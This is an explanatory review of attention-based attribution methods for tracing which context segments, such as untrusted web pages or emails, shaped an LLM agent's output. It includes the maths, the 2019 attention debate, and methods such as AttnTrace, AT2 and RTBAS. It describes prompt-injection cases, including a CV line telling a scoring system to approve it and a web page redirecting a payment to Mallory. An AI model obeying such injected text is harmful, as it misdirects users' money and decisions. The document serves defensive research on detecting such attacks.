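# Can attention-based attribution separate the influence of untrusted sources from benign context in long LLM sessions?

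## What does it mean to trace an output to a source?

Attention-based attribution methods estimate which parts of a language model's input shaped its output. They use attention weights, numbers the model already computes while generating text, to score each message, document or web page in the input. Interest in these scores comes largely from security. For example, an assistant that pays invoices takes in web pages and incoming emails along with its user's requests. Most of that text is unvetted, and when a payment goes to the wrong person, someone has to work out which text led to it. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from preprints from 2025 and 2026 and from small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect.

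Tracing an output to its source gets harder as a session grows. A session is one continuing exchange in which a model accumulates requests, documents, tool results and its own outputs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that an agent typically runs. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request come first. The agent may then fetch documents from a database and reason about its next step. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to a program such as a search engine or a bank interface. The program runs, its result goes back into the context, and the loop starts again. After a few dozen rounds, the context can hold text from dozens of sources, all of it available to the next step.

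### One sequence for text of every origin

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The separators that mark where the user's message ends and a tool result begins are also tokens. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) point out in *Origin Is All You Need* that the standard attention score between two tokens depends only on their content, not on where either came from. A model can learn to guess origin from separators and wording, but nothing in the architecture makes it act on the guess.

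Prompt injection exploits this gap by placing text in a model's input to make the model follow instructions that its user did not give. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in their CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview. Database software had a similar problem for years, with attackers typing commands into form fields. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats a field's contents as a command. A language model offers no equivalent guarantee because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as fully as they can fix the database problem.

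An untrusted source is an origin of text, such as a web page or an incoming email, that has no right to instruct the model. The model often needs text from these sources to do its task, so the text cannot always be withheld. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress what the agent picks up from its surroundings, but fail on tasks where the agent needs that information. Users can even want the agent to follow instructions in outside text, as when they ask it to install a program using the setup guide. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Instruction Override* that instruction-like wording cannot distinguish an attack from ordinary material.

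In an example adapted from *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay Alice for last month's order. The request gives no account number, so the agent looks up Alice's in the supplier record. While checking the order, the agent also opens a web page where someone has written that the payment should go to Mallory instead, with Mallory's account number. Neither the record nor the web page has any authority to instruct the agent. But the agent needs the record to pay Alice, so a rule that outside text must never affect a payment would block the user's own request.

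### How attention moves information

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at every position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at a position, the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

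One part of a layer is a small network that processes each position separately. The other is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head copies information from the stream at one position and adds it to the stream at another. Attention is worth examining because, in a pure transformer, only its heads move information between positions, as Xu, Li and colleagues stress in *Sightline* (2026). If the digits of Alice's account number get from the supplier record into the payment call, attention heads carry them there. Some newer hybrid models also have state-space layers, which carry information between positions by another route.

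Each head works with three kinds of vector. At the position $t$ where it is writing, it computes a query $q_t$. At every position $i$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head takes:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

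Here $a_{ti}$ is the attention weight that position $t$ gives to token $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. $W_O$ is a learned matrix that converts the result into a form the head can add to the stream. The left-hand formula is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. The products tend to grow with $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this growth stalls training, so the formula divides the products by $\sqrt{d}$.

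Suppose the agent is about to write the account number and, for simplicity, can attend to only three tokens: "Alice" from the user's request, and "44" and "71" from the supplier record. If $d$ is 4 and the query-key products are 0, 4 and 2, dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the tokens' values were the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, the weighted sum would be 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.15, and $W_O$ would turn that into the head's contribution to the stream.

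Tracing works with larger units than tokens. A segment is a stretch of the context that a method scores as one unit, such as the whole supplier record. Xu and colleagues define the reading mass of a segment $S$ as the sum of the attention weights on its tokens:

$$m_t(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ti}$$

The record's two tokens have weights of 0.67 and 0.24, so its reading mass is 0.91, leaving 0.09 for the request. These values are for one head at one position. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that Xu and colleagues tested, has 36 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads. A payment call 20 tokens long therefore yields 23,040 reading masses for the supplier record and as many for the web page. An attribution method has to reduce these to an attribution score, one number per segment, used to rank the segments by their estimated contribution to the output. It also needs access to the attention weights,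 which companies that serve closed models do not provide.

### Four things called influence

A reading mass of 0.91 describes where one attention head drew its information from. People who ask what influenced a payment usually mean more than that, and the literature uses "influence" and closely related terms for at least four different things.

In the weakest sense, an output traces to a source if the model read that source, meaning its attention heads gave the source some weight. The web page about Mallory is in the context, so it will get some weight whether or not the agent acts on it. Xu and colleagues give a real example from a program that inserts two segments, a query and a delimiter, into its call to a language model. The query determines the model's short answer. The model also reads the delimiter but doesn't use it. Researchers disagree about how far heavy attention to a source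 is evidence of any stronger connection.

A segment may also matter in the sense that the output would have been different without it. The removal test deletes a segment and measures how much less likely the recorded output becomes. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, write the score of a text $T_i$ as

$$s_i = p(O \mid I, T) - p(O \mid I, T \setminus T_i)$$

where $O$ is the output, $I$ the instruction and $T$ the full set of texts. If the payment call has a probability of 0.90 with the supplier record in place and 0.05 without it, the record scores 0.85. This looks like a direct measurement of cause, and often it is one, but it breaks when two texts can each do the job. Wang, Zou and colleagues give the case of a question about the release date of a television series, where one text in the context states the date and another is an injected command to output the same date. Delete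 either and the other still produces the answer, so both score close to zero. The same would happen to Alice's account number if it also appeared in an old email.

An auditor usually wants to know whether the output reflects the segment. Xu and colleagues call this reach. A segment reaches an output if the output visibly copies or transforms its content, or if the content determines a decision, a selection, a computed value or the format. An account number that appears in both the record and an old email can reach the payment from both places, even though deleting either one alone would leave the payment unchanged. A drawback of reach is that it requires a judgement about meaning. Xu and colleagues had three language models label each case and took the majority label. In their collection of calls from open-source programs, 12 to 14% of the segments did not reach the output, because the model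 ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request.

A source's right to decide also matters. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues count outside content as an injection when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In one of their test cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence submitted. A flat statement from the buyer that the authorised total is $1,074.99 counts as an injection, even without a command. But if the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, the buyer's text would be the proper source, even if the buyer were lying.

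So a source's right to decide covers only particular decisions. The supplier record may be authorised to settle which account belongs to Alice but not who gets the money. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues would class a wrong account number for Alice in that record as misinformation, because the record was the authorised source for that fact. Ordinarily, only independent evidence would expose the error. Even a flawless tracer would report only that the number came from the supplier record, which is the correct source for it.

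### Three jobs a tracer might do

Papers in this area also use tracers for different tasks, and good performance on one task is only weak evidence of good performance on the others.

Sometimes an investigator already knows that an output was bad and wants to find the text responsible, for example after the user's bank statement shows a transfer to Mallory. Wang, Zou and colleagues call this context traceback and define it as finding the $K$ texts that contribute most to a given output, with $K$ set in advance. They cite the incident in which Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The source was a joke comment on Reddit that the system had retrieved. Traceback assumes that something went wrong and only ranks the candidate texts, so it returns $K$ texts even if nothing went wrong.

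Detection starts without that knowledge. It means determining whether the context contains an injection at all, even if the agent behaved correctly. Suppose the agent reads the web page, ignores the injection in it and pays Alice. A detector should still flag the page, but a tracer that starts from the payment should return only the user's request and the supplier record, because the page didn't influence the payment.

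The remaining job is to judge whether an influence was legitimate. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) uses the term source role for whether a stretch of text is meant to serve as an instruction or as data. The trusted request and the input channel determine that role. A user who asks for a summary of an email has authorised only the summary, so any commands inside the email are data to summarise. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how agents' actions can be audited, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the related point that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. For the payment, Ahad and colleagues separate what drove the action from what the user authorised, and they found that evidence of what drove it does not reliably show whether the user authorised it.

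To separate untrusted influence from benign context in the payment example, a method would have to determine whether the supplier record and the web page each contributed to the output, and then treat them differently. Attention weights may help with the first step, but the second requires other information, such as a label on each source or an interpretation of the user's request.

### How tests score a tracer

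Tests of tracers report a few standard measures. Suppose four of a session's ten segments influence the output, and a tracer reports five segments, three of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 3/5, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the real influences that it finds, is 3/4, or 0.75. Its miss rate, the share that it fails to find, is 1/4, or 0.25. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which here gives 0.67.

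F1 for the influences alone does not measure how well the tracer identifies segments that did not influence the output. There were six such segments. The tracer labeled five segments as non-influences, four of them correctly, which gives a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.73 for that class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 values, 0.70.

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, which prevents a tracer from scoring well by reporting every segment. In the programs that Xu and colleagues studied, roughly 87% of segments reached the output, so such a tracer would have a precision of 0.87, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.93. But its F1 on the segments that did not reach the output would be zero, because it never identifies any of them, and its Macro-F1 would be about 0.47. Many papers print these measures as percentages, so a Macro-F1 of 47 on such data is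 the score of a tracer that does not distinguish between the two classes.

All of these depend on the tracer's threshold for reporting. AUROC avoids this by measuring the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose two segments that reached the output score 0.9 and 0.6, and three segments that didn't reach it score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The segment at 0.9 scores above all three negatives and the one at 0.6 scores above two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

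AUROC doesn't account for how common positives are, so it can make a detection method look much better than it is when positives are rare. If 10 of 1,000 sessions contain an injection, a detector that catches 9 of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean sessions can have an AUROC above 0.9. But about 50 of its 59 alarms will be false, a precision of roughly 15%.

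## Does heavy attention to a segment show that it influenced the output?

Heavy attention to a segment is evidence, but not proof, that the segment influenced the output. An attention head can give a segment most of its weight and pass on almost nothing from it, and a segment with very little weight can still determine the output. Researchers debated this in 2019, using classifiers far smaller and simpler than current language models. More recent work has proved exact results about single heads that show which inferences from attention are safe.

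### The dispute of 2019

Most models in the dispute combined a recurrent network with a single attention layer. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries information along, so its vector for each word also reflects the words around it. The attention layer averaged these vectors using its attention weights, and a classifier made a prediction from the average. Researchers often coloured the words in a text by attention weight and treated the darkest ones as the reasons for the prediction.

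In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which words influenced a model's prediction. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as a word's input changes slightly, and the other used how much the prediction changed when each word was removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention agreed with gradients at an average of 0.37 and with removal at about 0.30. On posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were around 0.1.

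Jain and Wallace also kept the trained model fixed and swapped in different attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste". They found other weights that fell mainly on "was" and left the output at 0.01, on a scale from 0 for negative to 1 for positive. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. There were exceptions. When the model classified a patient as diabetic from a hospital discharge summary, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in the summary revealed the diagnosis.

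Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer. They set chosen weights to zero in classifiers with five or ten classes, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Deleting the largest weight usually affected the output more than deleting a random one. But in their recurrent models with attention over sentences, deleting the largest weight left the predicted class unchanged in more than 85% of cases on all four datasets. Redundancy explains part of this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each indicate the topic.

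Serrano and Smith then deleted attention weights one after another until the predicted class changed. If attention ranked importance well, deleting the highest weights first should have changed the class quickly. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, deleting weights in order of gradient changed the class sooner at least 1.6 times as often as deleting them in order of attention did. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

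Both papers found attention more reliable in models that did little or no mixing of information between words before applying attention. On film reviews, Jain and Wallace measured an agreement between attention and gradients of about 0.65 in a model that averaged word vectors, against 0.37 in the recurrent model. They suspected that the recurrent network was the problem, because a weight on the vector for "waste" applies to everything the network has stored in that vector. Transformers have the same problem, because from the second layer on, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions.

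Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the swapping experiments. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to one number, so many sets of weights should be expected to give the same result.

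To make the test harder, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to reproduce the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. They succeeded, though the differences were usually less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. They then imposed the attention weights from the original and new models on a simpler classifier that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes records, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.75 with the original model's weights, 0.50 with the new model's and 0.40 with equal weights. So the original weights contained information about which words mattered. The new models' weights performed much worse than the original weights on three of the four datasets and equally well on the fourth.

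Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran the original models with equal attention weights throughout. On two news datasets, performance barely fell (F1 dropped from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those datasets were unsuitable for testing claims about attention. They accepted the evidence that attention weights agree only weakly with gradient and removal measures of importance, and they warned against treating attention as the only faithful account of a prediction. They mainly disagreed about what an explanation has to be, arguing that attention weights can offer one explanation of a prediction without ruling out others.

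None of the three papers tested a transformer. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested the question on small generative models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a constant to the query-key scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which raised the average attention on these tokens by 16 to 24%. The change had no clear effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a Llama model with about one billion parameters. Its effects on a third model were mixed and roughly cancelled out. This is weak evidence, because they ran the Llama models with only two random seeds each and confirmed the rise in attention at a distance of five tokens but not at the longer distances where they looked for effects.

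### What a single head can pass on

Xu and colleagues ask whether information could have got from a segment to the output at all, whereas the dispute is about how important the segment was. They start from the result (Lemma 3.1 in their paper) that a small change at an earlier position passes through a single attention head only in proportion to the attention weight on that position.

When the head writes at position $t$, it reads a vector $\hat h_s$, already rescaled by the layer, at each earlier position $s$. The key and value at $s$ are $k_s = W_K \hat h_s$ and $v_s = W_V \hat h_s$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The query $q_t$ depends only on position $t$, so a small change $\delta$ in $\hat h_s$ can affect the head's output only through the key or the value.

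The value changes by $W_V\delta$. The head multiplies every value by its attention weight, so this change adds $a_{ts} W_O W_V \delta$ to the output.

A change in the key alters how the head divides its attention. The query-key score for $s$, after division by $\sqrt d$, changes by $\varepsilon = q_t^\top W_K\delta/\sqrt d$. By the derivative of the softmax, the weight on $s$ rises by $a_{ts}(1-a_{ts})\varepsilon$, and the weight on every other token $i$ falls by $a_{ti}a_{ts}\varepsilon$. Write $\bar o_t = \sum_i a_{ti}v_i$ for the weighted average of the values. Multiplying each change in weight by the matching value and adding up gives $a_{ts}(v_s - \bar o_t)\varepsilon$. The key matters only to the extent that the value at $s$ differs from the average, because moving attention between identical values changes nothing. Together, the two parts change the head's output by approximately

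$$a_{ts}\left[\,W_O W_V\,\delta + \varepsilon\, W_O\,(v_s-\bar o_t)\,\right]$$

Both parts contain the factor $a_{ts}$. In the earlier example, a head gave weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to "Alice", "44" and "71", whose values were 0, 1 and 2, and the weighted average was 1.15. If the value of "71" rises by 0.1, the average rises by 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.024. Raising the value of "Alice" by the same amount raises the average by only 0.009. If the query-key score of "71" rises by 0.1 instead, the formula gives a rise of 0.24 × (2 − 1.15) × 0.1, or about 0.020, and recomputing the softmax gives 0.021.

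The factor in brackets differs from token to token and from head to head, so the lemma doesn't imply that a segment with twice the weight has twice the influence. It gives an upper bound on influence that shrinks with the weight. If the weight is exactly zero, the segment has no influence through that head. The softmax never produces an exact zero, though some models have layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens and set all other weights to zero. Xu and colleagues extend the bound from one head to a whole transformer by following attention from layer to layer.

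Lemma 3.1 covers only small changes to a vector, and replacing "71" with "72" in the supplier record is a jump from one vector to another. Xu and colleagues call the output's sensitivity to small changes local flow, and distinguish it from reach. In the refund dispute, the platform's order record authorised $899.99. If the model is almost certain of that amount, changing the record's vectors slightly will barely change the probabilities, so the local flow is close to zero. But the refund still reflects the record, so the record reaches the output. The lemma therefore limits local flow but guarantees nothing about reach.

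### Reading without writing

The lemma does not work in reverse, because a large weight does not guarantee any minimum influence. Proposition 3.4 in the same paper shows that for any pattern of attention weights, even one with almost all the weight on a single token, there is a head with exactly that pattern that passes on nothing from that token.

An attention head uses the product $W_O W_V$ to turn a token's vector into an addition to the residual stream. If that product is zero, the head adds nothing, no matter which tokens it attends to. A token can't affect the head's output through its key either, because the key only shifts attention among tokens that all contribute zero. Two heads with identical attention weights can therefore have completely different outputs, and any lower bound on local flow that depends only on attention weights must be zero.

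Xu and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step, so there is little reason to doubt the proposition. But it only shows that such heads can exist. A trained model is unlikely to contain a head whose $W_OW_V$ is exactly zero, and the practical question is how close to zero it gets in real heads.

A token can receive heavy attention and still contribute little to a head's output, at least in an older model. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a transformer with 144 attention heads that learned to fill in missing words. Earlier researchers had noticed that many of these heads attend heavily to the separator between two passages, and that changing these attention weights hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vector each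 token contributes, which is its attention weight multiplied by its transformed value. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the separator and punctuation marks had very large weights but made small contributions, because their transformed values were short.

They also found that the more attention the separator received, the shorter its transformed value tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This fits the view that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to copy, since their attention weights must still sum to one. A token that draws much attention whatever its content is called an attention sink. In current language models it is often the first token of the context, and Xu and colleagues leave that token out when they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the prompt.

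A token with a low attention weight can also add more to the sum than a token with a high one, if its value vector is long enough. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a token with an attention weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20. This token adds a vector of length 2 to the sum, twice as long as the one added by a token with all the weight and a value vector of length 1.

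Xu and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, multiplying each weight by the length of the transformed value, but report that it did not improve Macro-F1 for Qwen3-8B. That may be because their method already learns a separate weight for each head, which can compensate for heads that add only short vectors. Length also doesn't capture direction, and long vectors from two heads can cancel each other.

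### Heads that cancel each other

Proposition 3.6 uses such a cancellation to show that many natural ways of scoring segments must sometimes fail. Suppose two heads, A and C, read two segments, the web page about Mallory and the supplier record, and their attention depends only on token positions. Let $x_0$ be head A's output if it attended only to the web page, and let $x_1$ be its output if it attended only to the supplier record. Head C attends only to the web page and outputs $-0.6x_0$.

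| | Weight on web page | Weight on supplier record | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.6 | 0.4 | $0.6x_0 + 0.4x_1$ |
| Head C | 1 | 0 | $-0.6x_0$ |
| Sum | | | $0.4x_1$ |

If $x_0$ is 10 and $x_1$ is 5, A writes 8 and C writes −6, for a sum of 2. Doubling $x_0$ to 20 changes these outputs to 14 and −12, but the sum is still 2. Doubling $x_1$ to 10 instead raises the sum to 4. Only the supplier record, $x_1$, affects the sum, although both heads give the web page more weight.

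Some attention scores, such as the total, average or maximum over heads, never fall when a head attends more to a segment. Both heads attend more to the web page than to the supplier record, so these scores rank the page above the record, and any threshold low enough to report the record also reports the page. To report only the record, a score must count some attention against a segment. Subtracting 0.6 times the weight in head C from the weight in head A correctly gives 0 for the page and 0.4 for the record. The argument also holds for large changes to the page's content, because the page drops out of the sum.

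A general method can't specify in advance which heads to subtract, so Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples and let it give some heads negative weights. When they restricted it to scores that rise with attention, its AUROC fell from 0.965 to between 0.914 and 0.922. The labels in this test record reach, so the result is not limited to small changes.

The proposition predicts this drop, but the drop doesn't show that cancelling heads caused it. Negative weights could help for other reasons, such as by marking heads that mostly attend to sinks. The restricted classifier still ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly, so more attention usually did go with reach in these data.

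In the real program mentioned earlier, where the model reads a delimiter without using it, the unrestricted classifier scored the query at +5.7 and the delimiter at −6.7. The attention-based methods that Xu and colleagues tested for comparison reported the delimiter as an influence.

### Segments that matter despite faint attention

A tracer can't safely rule out a segment just because it received almost no attention. Lemma 3.1 seems to support doing so, but only for small changes. Proposition 3.5 gives a case where a larger change alters the output.

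Take a head that can attend to two tokens, one from a segment and one attention sink. Let a number $u$ stand for the segment's content, and let the token's query-key score be $20u$, while the sink's score stays at 0. The values of the two tokens favour different outputs. When $u$ is −1, the token's attention weight is

$$\frac{e^{-20}}{e^{-20}+1} \approx 2.1\times 10^{-9}$$

and the output follows the sink. When $u$ is 1, almost all the attention goes to the segment and the output flips. This doesn't contradict the lemma. Raising $u$ from −1 to −0.9 lifts the weight only to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which still has no visible effect. The segment's content determines its own key, so a large enough change in content can attract attention that the original text never received.

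Xu and colleagues compare this to a branch that a program doesn't take. If a program stops a payment when an account is marked "closed", the stopping instruction never runs for an account marked "active", but the payment still depends on the mark. A language model could process a status field in the supplier record the same way, using an attention head that gives almost no attention to "active" but would attend strongly to "closed".

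None of the segments that reached the output in their data were this extreme. In all 11,746 such cases for Qwen3-8B, at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads gave the segment a reading mass of 0.01 or more, and in the median case over 1,000 heads did. A rule that discarded only segments with fewer than 11 such heads would have lost none of the real influences.

But 0.01 is a low threshold. In a 200-token prompt, a head that spread its attention evenly would give that much to any two-token segment, so many unused segments will reach it too. The calls also came from ordinary open-source programs, where nobody was trying to influence a model with text that attracts little attention.

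The count is less informative about Proposition 3.5 itself, because the count covers reach, which depends on what a segment actually contained, while the proposition is about what would have happened with different content. If a status field contained "active" and the payment showed no sign of it, the labelling models could reasonably have labelled the field as not reaching the output. The field would then be missing from the 11,746 cases, even if changing it to "closed" would have stopped the payment.

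## How are attention weights turned into a score for each segment?

Tracing methods turn attention weights into attribution scores by averaging them, learning which attention heads to count, or both. The simplest method takes one average and needs no training. The most detailed method covered here keeps thousands of numbers per segment and learns from labelled examples how to weigh them. Most of the added complexity deals with attention sinks, heads that attend to a segment without using it, and similar segments that compete for attention.

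### Averaging over everything

All these methods can work from a record of what the model read and wrote. They run the model once more on the recorded context with the recorded output attached, so the model generates nothing new, and they collect the attention weights from the output back to the context. For a token $i$ of the context, the average over $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $n$ output tokens is

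$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{L H n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a^{\ell h}_{ti}$$

Direct averaging then scores a segment $S$ by the mean of $\bar a_i$ over its tokens. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve on this baseline.

Taking the mean attention over a segment's tokens keeps long documents from scoring high just because they are long. A sum would give the average share of attention the segment receives, which a long document can build up from hundreds of tokens that each get almost none. But the mean scores a segment too low when it has one important line among a lot of filler.

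Suppose the agent has paid Mallory and an investigator wants to know which text caused it. The candidates are Mallory's web page, a short delivery note and a shop's terms of sale, with these invented values of $\bar a_i$:

| Segment | Attention per token | Sum | Mean | Mean of top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 0.10, 0.08 and eight tokens at 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.039 |
| Delivery note | four tokens at 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
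| Terms of sale | 100 tokens at 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The sum ranks the terms of sale first, and the mean ranks the delivery note first. Only the last column ranks the web page first, because it leaves out the page's five tokens that receive the least attention.

### AttnTrace: the most-read tokens, on random subsets

The last column shows the first of two changes that make up AttnTrace. It averages only the $K$ tokens with the highest $\bar a_i$ in each segment, or all of the segment's tokens if there are fewer than $K$. The default is $K = 5$, and values between 5 and 10 worked best in tests by Wang, Geng and colleagues.

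Wang, Geng and colleagues use top-$K$ averaging because attention within a text concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, known as attention sinks. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect the content of the preceding sentence, and that the weights on the remaining tokens are mostly noise. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators and punctuation in BERT contributed little despite their large weights, which would be a reason to exclude sinks from the score. Both could be true, since a full stop inside a document need not behave like a separator between two passages. But top-$K$ averaging works only if the sinks in an influential text receive more attention than those in other texts. A harmless document with a few full stops that receive high attention would also get a high score.

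The second change deals with dispersion, the thinning of attention to each segment when several similar segments compete for it. AttnTrace draws a random subset of the segments, 40% by default, and computes the top-$K$ scores with only that subset in the context. It does this 30 times. If $e_b(S)$ is the score of segment $S$ in subset $b$, the final score is

$$\alpha(S) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[S \in \text{subset } b]\; e_b(S), \qquad B = 30$$

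where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the subset contains $S$ and 0 otherwise. With 50 segments, each subset holds 20. When one of two competing segments is in a subset, the other is there too with probability 19/49, or about 39%. So in roughly 61% of the subsets that contain the web page, a given rival is missing and can't take attention away from it.

The formula divides by 30, not by the number of subsets that contain $S$. A segment appears in 12 subsets on average, but counts from 9 to 15 are common. If two segments both score 0.04 whenever they appear, and one appears 15 times and the other 9 times, their final scores are 0.020 and 0.012. This random variation matters little when an injected text scores several times higher than everything else, but it can reorder segments with similar scores. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove the effect.

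The recorded output also stays the same in every subset, even when the subset lacks the text that led to it. The model then processes a payment to Mallory with no mention of Mallory in the context, so its attention has to go elsewhere. This adds to the scores of harmless segments.

### AT2: learning which heads to count

Direct averaging and AttnTrace weight all heads equally, although heads do very different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini was asked for the shortest field goal a kicker made in an American football game. As the model answered, one head attended to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals, while two other heads attended mostly to unrelated parts of the match report.

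Their method, AT2 (short for "Attribution with Attention"), gives each head a learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a segment by

$$w(S) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar m^{\ell h}(S)$$

where $\bar m^{\ell h}(S)$ is the head's reading mass for the segment, averaged over the output tokens. Say one head gives the supplier record 0.6 and the web page 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks the page first, by 0.45 to 0.35. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, the record comes first, by 0.55 to 0.17.

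AT2 learns the coefficients from the effects of removing context, so it needs no human labels. For each training example, it hides a random part of the context, half of it on average, by masking those tokens in every attention head. It then measures the log-odds of the recorded output, which suit a linear model better than probabilities do. AT2 predicts this value by summing the scores of the remaining segments, and training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between predicted and measured values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each.

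Because AT2 hides many segments at once, it partly avoids the removal test's problem with duplicates. If Alice's account number is in both the supplier record and an old email, the email is also hidden in half of the training runs where the record is hidden. On average, hiding the record has half the effect of hiding both, so each copy gets some credit in the training data.

Researchers disagree about whether the learned coefficients carry over to new kinds of text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 once on general instructions and once on the task at hand, and it did about equally well both times. Wang, Geng and colleagues suspect that the important heads differ from task to task, and AT2 did worse than direct averaging in their tests with planted false documents. The two groups used different tasks and also measured success differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on ordinary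 question answering, summarisation and reasoning, and judged its scores by how well they predicted the effect of removing segments, which is what AT2 learns to do. Their results are therefore weak evidence about text written by an attacker.

### RTBAS: weighting attention by its effect

Another way to discount useless attention is to ask what each weight did for the output. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, multiply each attention weight by a gradient. For context token $i$ and output token $o$, their importance score is approximately

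$$I_{i,o} = \sum_{\ell,h}\left|\, a^{\ell h}_{oi}\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_o}{\partial a^{\ell h}_{oi}} \right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_o$ is the loss, a number that rises as output token $o$ becomes less likely. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes with the weight, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero. If a head that passes on nothing puts a weight of 0.9 on a delimiter, the derivative is zero and the delimiter gets nothing from that head. Plain attention scores would count the full 0.9.

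Taking absolute values again overstates the influence of a segment whose contributions cancel across heads. In the earlier example of two heads that cancel, head A adds 6 from the web page and 2 from the supplier record, and head C adds −6 from the page. If the loss depends only on the total, the signed products are proportional to 6 − 6 = 0 for the page and 2 for the record, which is correct. With absolute values, they are proportional to 12 and 2, so the page gets six times the record's score even though it has no effect on the total.

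RTBAS then summarises these scores for each segment, which it calls a region. The summary includes the region's share of the total score, the same share adjusted for the region's length, and the 20th, 50th, 80th and 99th percentiles of its token scores. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, processes the regions in order and predicts whether the output depends on each one. Its input doesn't include separate scores for each head, so it can't correct the error caused by the cancelling pair.

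Zhong and colleagues trained this classifier on 40 labelled cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel, office and messaging tasks while attackers plant injections in tool results. Its accuracy was 85% on the training data and 81% on the test data. Those figures are hard to judge without knowing how many regions mattered, because a classifier can score well by always giving the more common answer.

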